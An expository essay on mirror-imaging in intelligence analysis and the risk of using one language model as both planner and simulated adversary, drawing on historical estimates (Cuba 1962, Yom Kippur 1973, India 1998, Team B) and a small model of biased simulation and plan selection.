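# Mirror-imaging when one AI model plays both the planner and the adversary

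## What mirror-imaging is and how one model comes to play both sides

Mirror-imaging is the error of predicting another party's behaviour by assuming that it shares one's own values, knowledge and way of reasoning. The term is used in intelligence analysis, where analysts judge from incomplete information what foreign governments and armed groups are likely to do. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of essays first written for CIA analysts, describes mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. Analysts who don't know how the other side will act assume it will do what the United States would do in its place. For example, an analyst who starts a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror-imaging. Critics have blamed the practice for serious misjudgements, including the 1962 American estimate that the Soviet Union would not station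 nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Suppose a government wants to send a supply convoy to its garrison on a disputed island. Its planners expect the rival state across the strait to protest but let the ships pass, because a clash would wreck the rival's trade, and the planners themselves would protect trade. But the rival's president faces a restless officer corps and would rather lose a year of exports than look weak in front of it, so gunboats meet the convoy. The planners reasoned correctly from the priorities they assumed, but those priorities were their own, not the president's.

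Heuer allows mirror-imaging when an analyst has no insight into what another country is thinking, because it may then be the only method left, but he considers it a mistake to put much confidence in the result. The guess will sometimes be right because the opponent happens to think like the analyst, but the analyst cannot tell from their own reasoning whether that is so.

One old remedy is to have someone play the opponent. A red team is a group of people, or now programs, that takes the adversary's part to find weaknesses in a plan or system. Heuer gives the example of an official who runs an American facility abroad and fears a terrorist attack. The official could ask the security staff to review their own arrangements, which they will be tempted to find satisfactory, or assign a few people to write real plans for attacking the building. A wargame is a more elaborate version, in which players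 make decisions in a simulated conflict and an adjudicator decides the results. In a typical game, according to War on the Rocks, two opposing teams develop courses of action and write orders, and a panel of experts works out what happens, sometimes with dice. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes wargames played for fun from serious ones, which experts use to explore the strategic implications of decisions.

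Heuer insists that merely imagining how a foreign leader would react, which analysts do all the time, is not role-playing. Someone has to act out the role, with other people playing other roles, before the usual habits of thought loosen.

### Language models as planners and opponents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. After each attempt, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Training leaves the model with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible answers before it is given evidence about the particular case. For example, if a model is asked how a state responds to a blockade, with no state named, it will rate some answers as far more probable than others.

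Developers then put the model through post-training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful, safe assistant with a default character. Both stages probably shape how a model handles strategy. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of leading models in simulated nuclear crises, attributes their strategic reasoning to the general human discourse and strategic literature in their training text. Post-training with human feedback appeared to set thresholds for escalation without ruling it out. The models also differed substantially from one another, so using a different model may bring a different outlook.

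A user turns an assistant into an opponent by writing a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to play and describes that person's or state's traits, aims and limits. The model is then a simulated adversary, against which someone can test a plan. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), models play out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. "Denmark" and "Russia" in the results each refer to a particular model given a particular role prompt, so the findings describe the behavior of prompted models rather than of the states themselves.

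The planning model is the language model that writes or recommends the plan. The same model comes to play the adversary as well mostly because this is convenient. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, and an office that has bought access to one will naturally use it for both. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists both predicting adversary moves and generating recommended actions among the future uses of the technology. Snow Globe, a wargaming system described by Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), can supply both a player's assistant and the player's opponent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) treats writing military plans as a game among several agents and records how candidate plans perform in a wargame.

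The same model can also serve as the adjudicator. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper on wargames run with language models, points out that the model's text then determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality. Matlin expects failures that include "role collapse" and a "failure of strategic imagination", and concludes that no such game should inform planning or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

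### Three ways to seat the models

The loose phrase "one model on both sides" covers different set-ups, and they share different things.

The simplest case is a single conversation. A user asks a model for a convoy plan and then, in the same chat, asks how the rival will respond. Both sides share everything, including the plan, its secret parts and any reasoning the model wrote down along the way. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this kind of sharing on simulated social encounters, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long superseded. They compared a single model that knew everybody's private goals and wrote the whole scene with separate agents that each played one character and saw only that character's goal. The single writer's characters achieved their goals significantly more often, by GPT-4's scoring. When the task was haggling over a sale,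 its characters always reached a deal, while the separate agents tended to walk away once success looked unlikely. When the separate agents could read each other's goals, they still scored well below the single writer in the haggling task. So having one model write both sides seems to reduce conflict by more than shared secrets can explain.

A more careful operator runs two instances of one model. An instance is a separate run of the same weights with its own input, so the adversary's instance receives only what the operator passes to it. Testing or training a system against copies of itself is called self-play. The operator can now hide the plan from the adversary, but both instances still share the same weights, training data and post-training character. Hiding the plan also takes deliberate engineering. The original version of SOTOPIA, a widely used framework for social simulation, broadcasts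 one shared observation to every agent at each turn. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports that this leaks information once a third agent joins, and the fix was to have the software build a separate view for each agent.

The operator can also use two different models. This is called cross-play, which means testing a system against opponents or partners it was not trained with. The models have different weights, but their training data overlap because developers draw on much the same public text, and companies that post-train separately still aim for rather similar assistants. How much independence the operator gains depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two models are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The opponent can also be a purpose-built world model instead of a persona. In *IFPV* (2026), a language model drafts the operational plan, and a world model that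 represents movement, weapon range and damage acts against it.

| Shared by planner and adversary | One conversation | Two instances of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | In large part |
| Post-training character | Yes | Yes | Separately made, often similar |
| Sight of the plan | Complete | Whatever the operator passes on | Whatever the operator passes on |

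Human organisations have long done something similar. Heuer describes a CIA office that sent each research report to three analysts from other branches, on the theory that an author's immediate colleagues probably share the author's mind-set and are the least likely to challenge it.

### Projection, leakage and infidelity

A simulated rival that lets the convoy through may be unrealistic for several reasons, which look alike in a transcript but need different fixes.

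Mirror-imaging proper is projection, a measurable shift in what a model says about another party, caused by the model's own goals or habits and not by evidence about that party. To detect it, an experimenter holds the evidence fixed and changes only the party doing the judging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, did this with negotiations between language models over five issues, where a private points table set each side's priorities. They kept the transcripts fixed and asked a reader model with its own points table to name a negotiator's top priority. The reader answered correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6% of the time on the same transcripts when the tables were opposed. A reader going by the evidence alone would have given the same answers both times. The design is sound, but one model answered every question, so the size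 of the gap may not carry over to other models.

The test by Li and colleagues covers only part of what matters for planning, because it varied a stake written into the prompt. In a well-run test with two instances, the adversary never receives the planner's goals, but the two still share habits learned in training. Detecting projection from those habits requires a different comparison. The experimenter asks the model, with no persona, what it would do in the rival's position, then asks it to play the rival, and compares both answers with what real rivals did. The model is projecting if its errors as the rival lean towards its own choice and another model's errors in the same role lean elsewhere.

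Leakage occurs when the planner's intentions pass into the adversary's moves. Suppose the convoy plan includes a secret northern route, and the simulated rival posts its gunboats in the north. The rival has acted on something it could not know, which is a different error from reasoning like the planner. A researcher can test for leakage by writing a second version of the plan with a southern route and checking whether the gunboats move. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built 480 such pairs from short fictional scenes in which the model's input contained a fact that its character could not have perceived. Across 11 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), characters used information from speech in a language they did not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear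 72 points more often. Most of these models correctly identified what the character could perceive when asked, but their characters still used the hidden fact. Four of the models also had to choose where their characters searched, and the hidden fact shifted that choice by 49 to 63 points.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked, so the fault is avoidable. But changing only the layout of the scene record raised leakage in one open-weight model from 0 to 62 points. Keeping the secret out of the input and giving the model only what its character could observe worked reliably, reducing average leakage across the open-weight models from about 61 points to zero. Hiding the plan from the model when it plays the adversary therefore prevents leakage, though it does not reduce projection. A new model that can still read the plan may leak as badly as the old one.

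Infidelity covers the remaining ways of getting the adversary wrong, including refusal, stereotype and ignorance. Refusal is usually visible. In Zhang's experiment, for example, a content filter returned blanks for 65 of 3,936 prompts to one model. Stereotype shows when the simulated leader behaves much the same whichever leader the prompt names. Ignorance should shrink when the prompt supplies the missing facts. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against human players from NATO countries. The system kept up coherent pressure on them, but NSI judged it weak on leadership psychology, strategic culture and the volatile, personal way decisions are made in Russian crises. The system may have lacked knowledge of Russian leaders or replaced their outlook with its own, and NSI's judgment alone is not enough to tell which.

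The line between an unfaithful portrayal and mirror-imaging is blurred here, because mirror-imaging happens when a model knows too little about the adversary and substitutes its own outlook. A model that knows little about the rival president might produce a cartoon strongman, which is unfaithful but not projection. If it instead produces a cautious guardian of trade because it recommends caution to everyone, it is projecting.

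### What sharing a model might cost

A model's portrayal of Russia can reflect the model's own assumptions rather than Russia's outlook even when human officers do all the planning, but those officers may at least notice that the simulated adversary behaves strangely. If the same model also does the planning, both sides may share the same error. The plan then relies on a wrong assumption about the rival, and the simulated rival behaves as the plan assumes, so the exercise doesn't reveal the error and the planners become too confident in the plan.

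It is an empirical question whether using one model for both the planner and the adversary causes a simulation to miss things that real adversaries do. If it does, two further questions are how often this happens and whether using a different model for the adversary recovers what was missed.

The answers depend on whether one measures persona fidelity or coverage. Persona fidelity is how closely a simulated person's or group's behaviour matches the record of the real one. Coverage is the share of the real adversary's moves that a simulation produces at least once. A simulation can score well on one and poorly on the other. If the rival has protested at ninety convoys and sent gunboats against ten, a simulated rival that always protests matches the record nine times in ten, but it never sends gunboats, the move that sinks ships, so it covers only one of the two moves.

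A clean experiment would change only the model that plays the adversary, keeping the scenario, the persona prompt and what the adversary sees of the plan constant, and compare both versions with what the real adversary did. Any real moves that the outside model predicts and the planner's own model misses show what is lost by using one model for both sides. If both miss the same moves, swapping models has not helped. The comparison with the real adversary is the hard part. Mather, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that it is already hard to establish how well language models replicate one's own players in a wargame, and that how well they replicate an adversary is "the much harder question".

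## Intelligence failures blamed on mirror-imaging

Past intelligence failures, unlike most simulations, usually let us compare a written prediction with what the real adversary did. Three come up often in discussions of mirror-imaging: the American estimate of September 1962 on Soviet arms in Cuba, the Israeli and American surprise at the war of October 1973, and the American surprise at India's nuclear tests in May 1998. All three have other possible explanations. The other side may have deceived the analysts, the analysts may have had too little information, or the right answer may seem obvious only in hindsight.

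### Cuba, 1962

Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. On 19 September the US Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the American intelligence agencies, issued Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The board judged that the deliveries were mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It considered whether the Soviet Union might also deploy ballistic missiles that could reach the United States, and granted that these would bring a considerable military advantage. But it thought a submarine base more likely, and considered either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" because both would mean taking far greater risks than Moscow had taken before. The first missiles had landed in Cuba eleven days earlier. An American U-2 spy plane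 photographed a missile site on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for such estimates, later wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked for indirect signs. The weapons they knew about suited the defence of the island, and Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises. The analysts also supposed that the Soviets must know how outraged Americans were at having a Communist government in Cuba. They therefore did not expect Moscow to take such a risk, least of all in Cuba.

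The analysts had evidence of Soviet caution and American outrage, but much less evidence that Soviet leaders understood the outrage. They assumed that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, knew what they knew about American opinion. This is mirror-imaging of knowledge rather than of values. Their conclusion depended on this assumption, because a cautious leader who underestimates a danger may take a risk that a better-informed one would refuse.

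Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba are still in dispute. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a staff study based on information available up to December 1963, puts the balance of power first. Forty launchers in Cuba would have increased Soviet strategic missile capability against the United States by more than 60 percent, and much faster than building long-range missiles at home. The study argues that Khrushchev expected Washington to acquiesce, as it had over the Berlin Wall, and believed he could withdraw the missiles if he was wrong. *Blundering on the brink*, by Radchenko and Zubok, draws on Soviet documents released much later and gives more weight to his fear that the United States would invade Cuba. Khrushchev also thought the missiles would stay secret until they were in place, because the commander of his missile forces had told him that palm trees would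 hide them. Officers who surveyed the sites found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart, but their finding apparently never reached him.

On both accounts, Khrushchev saw a way around the American reaction. The analysts had correctly identified fear of invasion as one Soviet motive. But as Kent admits, they didn't consider that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent than the weapons already arriving.

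Kent was irritated by the suggestion that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes, which he considered a basic part of their work. He believed they had judged the situation correctly and Khrushchev had blundered. The United States reacted as the analysts had expected, and the Soviets backed down. Kent argued that no method of estimating can predict when an opponent is about to make a dramatic mistake. He also thought analysts shouldn't simply list the worst things an opponent might do, because their readers would either stop listening or get scared and choose a bad policy.

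Michael Douglas Smith replied to Kent more than forty years later in the same CIA journal, with *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). He finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone had questioned the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. He writes that the analysts' model of a Soviet leader was essentially "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". If they had written the assumption down, somebody might have asked how well Moscow understood the American mood, and Washington might have explained it to the Soviets directly. Smith concedes that this might not have changed the forecast, but thinks it could have led the analysts to qualify it. According to the CIA staff study, a warning might have had little value, since Khrushchev could start the deployment, watch the American response and still pull back.

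Smith is right that the analysts wrongly assumed Khrushchev knew how Washington would react. Khrushchev did make a mistake, but he could have foreseen it only if he had known that. Kent's stronger point is that blunders are hard to forecast, because an analyst needs some reason to expect a particular one. Such a reason was available, though. Kent himself suggests, with hindsight, that American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos may have persuaded the Soviets that American resolve was softening.

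One senior official, director of central intelligence John McCone, did expect missiles. He argued in August that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. When a U-2 found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, he concluded that the Soviets had put them there to blind American reconnaissance. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, also reports that McCone suggested faking a provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. McCone's success shows that an official with the same information could reach the right answer, but it doesn't prove that he understood Khrushchev better than the analysts did, because a hard-liner who regularly expects the worst of an opponent will sometimes be right.

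Soviet deception was thorough. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes planners who wrote everything by hand, and troops bound for the Caribbean with skis and felt boots. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. Hansen thinks that analysts trained to recognise deception would probably have discovered the missiles long before October. But the secrecy mainly explains why the analysts had no evidence of missiles. They still had to decide what to believe without that evidence, and they thought missiles were unlikely because of what they assumed the Soviets knew.

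Limited reconnaissance does less to explain the estimate than to explain why it stood for the following month. On 10 September, senior officials feared that the new anti-aircraft missiles would bring down a U-2, so they confined the flights to offshore routes and short passes over central and eastern Cuba. Holland dates the arrival of recognisable missile equipment near San Cristóbal, in the west, to 17–18 September. Better flights could hardly have changed an estimate issued on the 19th, but they might have overturned it within days. The CIA's acting director objected to the restrictions but couldn't get them lifted, especially after the estimate reinforced the general view that missiles were unlikely. That mistaken expectation about the adversary therefore also hindered the search for evidence that would have corrected it.

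Hindsight accounts for some of the criticism too. Kent recalls more than a thousand reports from human observers in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made the analysts stop and think, but those all arrived after 19 September. Critics therefore can't fairly blame the analysts for overlooking them, though they can still blame them for an assumption that nobody had checked.

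### Israel's "Concept", 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles capable of striking deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. These assumptions were later known as the Concept. Since Egypt still lacked the aircraft, Israeli analysts took the Egyptian troop movements near the Suez Canal for an exercise.

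American analysts made much the same mistake. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a CIA veteran, describes it. CIA analysts believed that shrewd authoritarian leaders did not start wars they would lose badly, because defeat would threaten their hold on power. They also thought Egypt needed several years to rebuild the air force that Israel had destroyed in 1967. On the day of the attack, the CIA gave Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, an assessment that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun.

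Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, calculated differently. By Davis's account, he was convinced that he would lose power unless he risked a war, and he hoped that fighting would restart negotiations over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. He didn't need to defeat Israel outright for that. He also didn't need to wait for a new air force, because he planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet anti-aircraft missiles.

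The Concept's condition about aircraft came from Egyptian sources, which makes it a less clear case of mirror-imaging than it first appears. It looks like one because Israel had won the 1967 war largely through air power, and its analysts might have supposed that Egypt would also put air power first. The most important Egyptian source was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who passed Israel information about the weapons that Egyptian leaders wanted from Moscow before they would fight. This appears to have been their real position until October 1972, when Sadat told his commanders to prepare for war with the weapons they had.

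The Concept began as a fairly accurate report of Egyptian thinking and then went out of date. An analyst from a country outside the conflict could easily have reached the Israeli conclusion from the same Egyptian material. If so, the condition about aircraft was not a projection of Israeli priorities, although those priorities may have made it easier to believe.

Projection is more plausible in the step from "Egypt cannot win" to "Egypt will not attack". That step assumes that a government starts a war only to win it on the battlefield. Sadat wanted a war that would change the diplomatic situation, and a limited success could be enough for that. The American analysts seem to have relied on this assumption directly, as a general belief about what sensible rulers do.

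Deception also played a larger part than in the Cuban estimate, because it supported the analysts' central belief. Davis writes that Sadat's government deliberately reinforced the argument that Egypt couldn't fight until it had rebuilt its air force. A false belief is easiest to encourage when analysts already hold it, whether it came from their own habits of thought or from a well-placed source.

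The analysts then did not revise the belief as warnings accumulated. A CIA supervisor told Davis a decade later that his staff had decided not to panic until they saw one particular sign, then waited for a second, and then decided not to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw a third. By then the war had started. Davis uses the episode mainly to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits a belief and discount evidence that doesn't, but he also mentions Sadat when discussing mirror-imaging. Both descriptions can be right, since a belief is equally hard to give up whether analysts projected it onto Sadat or borrowed it from someone else.

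American and Israeli intelligence agreed that war was unlikely, but the Americans had partly based their view on the Israeli one, so their agreement was much weaker confirmation than two independent judgments would have been. This matters for anyone who wants to use a second model to check the first.

### India's nuclear tests, 1998

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had tested three nuclear devices, its first tests since 1974. A second round followed two days later. American intelligence had reported no sign that tests were imminent. When a senator called to ask what had happened, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, answered that "we didn't have a clue", according to Skinner's *Qualitative Analysis for the Intelligence Community*.

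Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to investigate. Jeremiah presented his findings at a press conference on 2 June (CIA, 1998). He said that intelligence officials and policymakers had expected the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that had just taken office, to "behave as we behave". They assumed that its election platform, like a Western one, was full of promises that a politician may drop once in power. They also saw no reason for India to sacrifice economic advantages by testing.

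The BJP had good reasons to hurry. Its previous government, in 1996, had lasted 13 days, and it now led a coalition of 14 parties. According to Skinner, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the BJP prime minister, had approved a test as soon as he took office in 1996. American intelligence noticed, and Washington pressed him to reverse course. He soon lost a parliamentary vote and left office anyway. He campaigned for testing again in 1998.

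Indian officials justified the tests on security grounds. On the day of the first round, the government's Press Information Bureau cited the nuclear environment in India's neighbourhood. A month later Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian official, gave a fuller list of reasons at the United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998), including the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons in the region and a world nuclear order that excluded India. These public justifications may leave out domestic politics, but they point to benefits that the American calculation of economic costs had underrated.

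Mirror-imaging explains more of this case than of the other two. The analysts had evidence that this particular party had promised tests and had already tried to carry one out, but they discounted it because of a general belief that campaign promises don't bind politicians. They may have been wrong about American politicians too, since Skinner cites research finding that campaign promises in the United States are often binding once the candidate wins.

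But Jeremiah blamed only part of the failure on mirror-imaging. Asked how much of it was a failure of American intelligence and how much a success of Indian secrecy, he replied, "About equal." Only a few senior Indians knew about the plan. India had learned from 1995–96, when American diplomats and press reports revealed some of what American surveillance could see. Indian officials had also said publicly that they would not test. The United States had few human sources, and Jeremiah knew of one analyst regularly assigned to the task.

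Jeremiah's team had ten analysts review the old material for about five days, and they could piece together signs of preparation. But similar activity had gone on at intervals since the early 1990s, so analysts in 1998 would have had to spot what was unusual about the last few days. Jeremiah rejected a reporter's suggestion that the indications had been very strong.

Jeremiah also mentioned that several other countries had not predicted the tests. If their analysts had no particular attachment to American ideas about politics, secrecy probably explains more of the failure than the phrase "behave as we behave" suggests. But those analysts may have shared the belief that no government would accept economic sanctions for the sake of a test. Jeremiah's public remarks don't settle which explanation is right, and he warned reporters that he had to leave out many of his recommendations because they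 were classified.

### Team B and the danger of overcorrecting

In 1976 critics of the CIA accused it of mirror-imaging and believed that its estimates understated Soviet ambitions. They got the chance to correct this themselves when George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed to an experiment in which outside panels would study the same intelligence as the government's analysts. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

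Team B argued that American analysts had wrongly assumed the Soviets shared the American view of nuclear weapons, in which each side mainly wants enough to deter the other. Team B thought Soviet leaders wanted superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. The objection was reasonable in principle, because Soviet military writers did discuss nuclear war in terms that differed from American deterrence theory, and analysts who counted missiles without reading those writers could miss the difference.

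Yet the panel overstated Soviet strength. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they actually had. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed systems for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so already. If an analyst treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment, almost nothing can prove the analyst's theory wrong.

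The panel's selection helps explain the result, because its members were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did. They had strong assumptions of their own, and an adversary who is always ruthless and always hiding something can be as unrealistic as one who thinks like an American. Replacing the CIA's assumptions with theirs did not make the estimates reflect Soviet thinking any better.

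Asking people to act the enemy carries a similar danger. Kent describes an intelligence service's team, including several former Communists, that was set up to simulate the Kremlin's staff. They soon produced impeccable Marxist answers to Soviet problems, which Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have taken seriously. He was hostile to the idea and gives no record of the team's predictions, so his story is weak evidence against red teams in general. But he describes a recognisable failure, in which the players replace their own outlook with a stereotype of the enemy's.

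Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who studied the American intelligence agencies, doubts that trying to think like a foreigner works without special preparation. He uses his own mistake as an example in *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005). As a student in 1989, he expected the Chinese government to compromise with the protesters in Tiananmen Square, partly because he couldn't imagine soldiers killing students in the United States. Years later he interviewed hundreds of people in and around Beijing. Many associated student movements with the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's young Red Guards attacked supposed enemies of the state, and they feared a return to disorder. Johnston had lacked that context in 1989, and he could not have learned it by trying harder to imagine the Chinese point of view.

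### Did the proposed remedies work?

Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts more systematically, especially after events such as the election of a new government. He also suggested using contrarian analysts, who would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence and then test it. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, Tenet (1998) accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations. Skinner notes that Tenet also called for a permanent system for subjecting analysis to contrary views. Israeli military intelligence had taken a similar step after 1973 by creating a unit to argue against prevailing assessments.

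Smith recommends more formal methods, such as listing the assumptions behind a forecast so that others can challenge them. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts write down every reasonable explanation and compare the evidence against each, instead of judging their favourite on its own. These methods seem well suited to the Cuban error, which rested largely on a single unstated assumption. They would have helped less against the Concept, because an Israeli analyst who checked the assumption about aircraft would have found good Egyptian evidence for it, and would have needed to ask how recent that evidence was.

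There is little evidence that any of this improves forecasts. Davis, who favoured such exercises, says that analysts usually keep their original judgment after a challenge. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it makes them re-examine their reasons, and sometimes they collect different information or become less confident. He bases this on fifty years in the profession, not on measured results. Skinner reports that researchers still debate whether structured techniques improve analysis.

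Jeremiah told reporters that some CIA analysts would say they had already considered contrary views about India before the tests and had reached the same conclusion as they had for the previous decade. If they were right, the agency was already using a version of the remedy when the failure happened.

Experts can fail for a related reason. Davis describes an analyst who had worked on Iran for more than twenty years, spoke Farsi and had visited several times. In August 1978 the analyst judged that the country was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and the shah fell from power within months. Davis argues that experts learn how a country normally behaves, which makes them good at ordinary forecasts but slow to recognise an exception. Hiring more experts should reduce errors that come from ignorance, such as Johnston's about China, but may do little to prevent errors about a break with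 the past. Holland quotes a later remark by Kent that the most respected American specialists on the Soviet Union would have opposed McCone in 1962.

### Why failures cannot show how often the error happens

These cases establish that mirror-imaging happens and show some of the ways it works, but they can't show how often analysts make the error or how often it leads them to wrong conclusions.

Governments investigate surprises but rarely investigate when a foreign leader does what analysts expected, so nobody records how many correct forecasts also came from imagining what a sensible person would do. Kent claims that formal estimates had been correct in hundreds of cases. He says such judgments assumed that the foreign leader was sane, well informed and aware of his country's interests, which are much the same assumptions that failed over Cuba.

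Suppose analysts make 200 forecasts by putting themselves in the opponent's place, and 190 are right. Investigators study the ten failures and correctly find mirror-imaging in every one. But the method failed only 5 percent of the time, and it may still have been the best available. To find out, the investigators would need the record of all 200 forecasts and the results of a different method on the same questions.

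Mirror-imaging is also easy to diagnose after the fact, because whenever a government does something surprising, a critic can say that the analysts assumed it would think as they did. That can be misleading. In the case of the Concept, a belief that looked like Israeli projection had come largely from Egypt. To tell whether an assumption was projection, an investigator has to trace where the analysts got it, and for most failures the public record isn't detailed enough.

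## Why a shared prior hides an adversary's moves

Historical records rarely state how likely analysts thought a move was, and nobody knows how likely it really was. In a small mathematical model, we can set both probabilities and calculate what a planner loses by relying on the wrong one.

### A plan that wins only in simulation

Suppose a planner has to choose among several plans. Once the planner has chosen plan a, the rival makes a move m, and the result is worth u(a, m) to the planner. The simulated adversary makes each move with probability q(m), and the real adversary makes it with probability t(m). The average result of plan a in simulation is

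V(a, q) = Σ q(m) × u(a, m),

where Σ means adding up over all the moves. The average result in reality, V(a, t), is the same sum with t in place of q.

A planner who trusts the simulation picks the plan with the highest V(a, q). Call this plan a(q), and call the plan that does best against the real rival a(t). The loss from planning against q is then

V(a(t), t) − V(a(q), t).

In the earlier example of the convoy to the disputed island, Plan A sends the ships without an escort, which is worth 10 if the rival lets them pass and −50 if gunboats meet them. Plan B flies the supplies in small loads and is worth 4 whatever the rival does. The real rival sends gunboats with probability 0.20, but the simulated rival sends them with probability 0.001.

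| | Rival lets the ships pass | Rival sends gunboats | Average in simulation | Average in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −50 | 9.94 | −2 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The planner chooses A, expects 9.94 and gets −2 on average. Plan B would have brought 4, so the loss is 6.

The simulator didn't need to be accurate to prevent this. Plan A is better when the probability of gunboats is below 0.10, and plan B is better above that, so even an estimate of 0.12, which is far too low, would have led the planner to choose plan B. Missing a move affects the decision only when knowing about the move would change it. If the real probability were 0.05, for example, the planner could overlook gunboats and still choose correctly.

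Coverage, the share of real moves that turn up at least once, depends on the number of runs. A move with probability q(m) fails to appear in n independent runs with probability (1 − q(m))ⁿ. If the real adversary has K different moves, the expected coverage is therefore

(1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − q(m))ⁿ],

where the sum covers those K moves. In 100 runs, the simulated rival sends gunboats at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. It is practically certain to let the ships pass at least once, so expected coverage is about 55%. The planner would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing gunboats. Ten encounters with the real rival would reveal them with a probability of 89%.

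Seeing the gunboats once may not help either. If they appear in one run out of 100, plan A still averages 9.4, and a program that compares averages will choose it. They would have to appear in more than ten of the runs to change the ranking. A person who read the one unusual transcript might ask whether the real rival could do the same, so coverage is most useful when somebody reads the rare runs individually.

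A human officer who put the chance of gunboats at 15% would be surprised to see none in 100 runs. A planning model that shares the simulator's prior would also give gunboats a low probability, so its agreement with the simulation is no evidence about the rival.

A real model can give different probabilities when it writes a plan and when a persona prompt tells it to play a nervous president. The calculation shows what happens if the prompt doesn't change q(m) enough. Finding out how much the prompt does change it requires experiments.

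### Why more runs don't help

The simulated average has two kinds of error. Random error comes from luck in a finite set of runs, and it shrinks as the planner adds runs. For plan A, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random error, is about 0.19 after 100 runs and 0.019 after 10,000. Bias is the difference between the simulator's long-run average and the true value. For plan A, the bias is 11.94 no matter how many runs the planner adds, so extra runs only make the planner more confident in a wrong average.

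*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes the same problem in surveys where a language model stands in for the respondents. In its illustration, the true share is 40% but the model's share is 60%. The confidence interval is wide enough to include the true share when there are only a handful of simulated answers, but becomes too narrow to include it from about 18 answers onwards.

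They solve this by limiting the number of simulated answers. They test the model on similar questions that real people have answered, and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still usually contain the real result. This number also roughly measures how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. A planner could try the same with a rival's past decisions, but there is very little data to test against if the rival is a president who has faced three crises.

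*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) makes a related distinction for simulations in general, between error from running a simulation too few times and error in the assumptions that go into it. It also offers a measure of whether more computing would help. Its method estimates the second kind of error from real data about the inputs, which for a simulated adversary would be records of what the real adversary did.

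### Choosing the best plan favours hidden weaknesses

Planners usually simulate many plans and keep the one with the best score. This introduces a further error, which Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each plan's score is an unbiased estimate with some random error, the plan with the highest score will often have been lucky, so its real result will tend to be worse than its score.

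For three equally good plans whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is on average 0.85 too high. The overstatement is smaller when one plan really is better than the others, because luck then has less effect on which plan wins. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. The overstatement rises with the number of candidates. For equally good options with independent errors, it is about 1.03 standard deviations with four candidates and 1.77 with sixteen.

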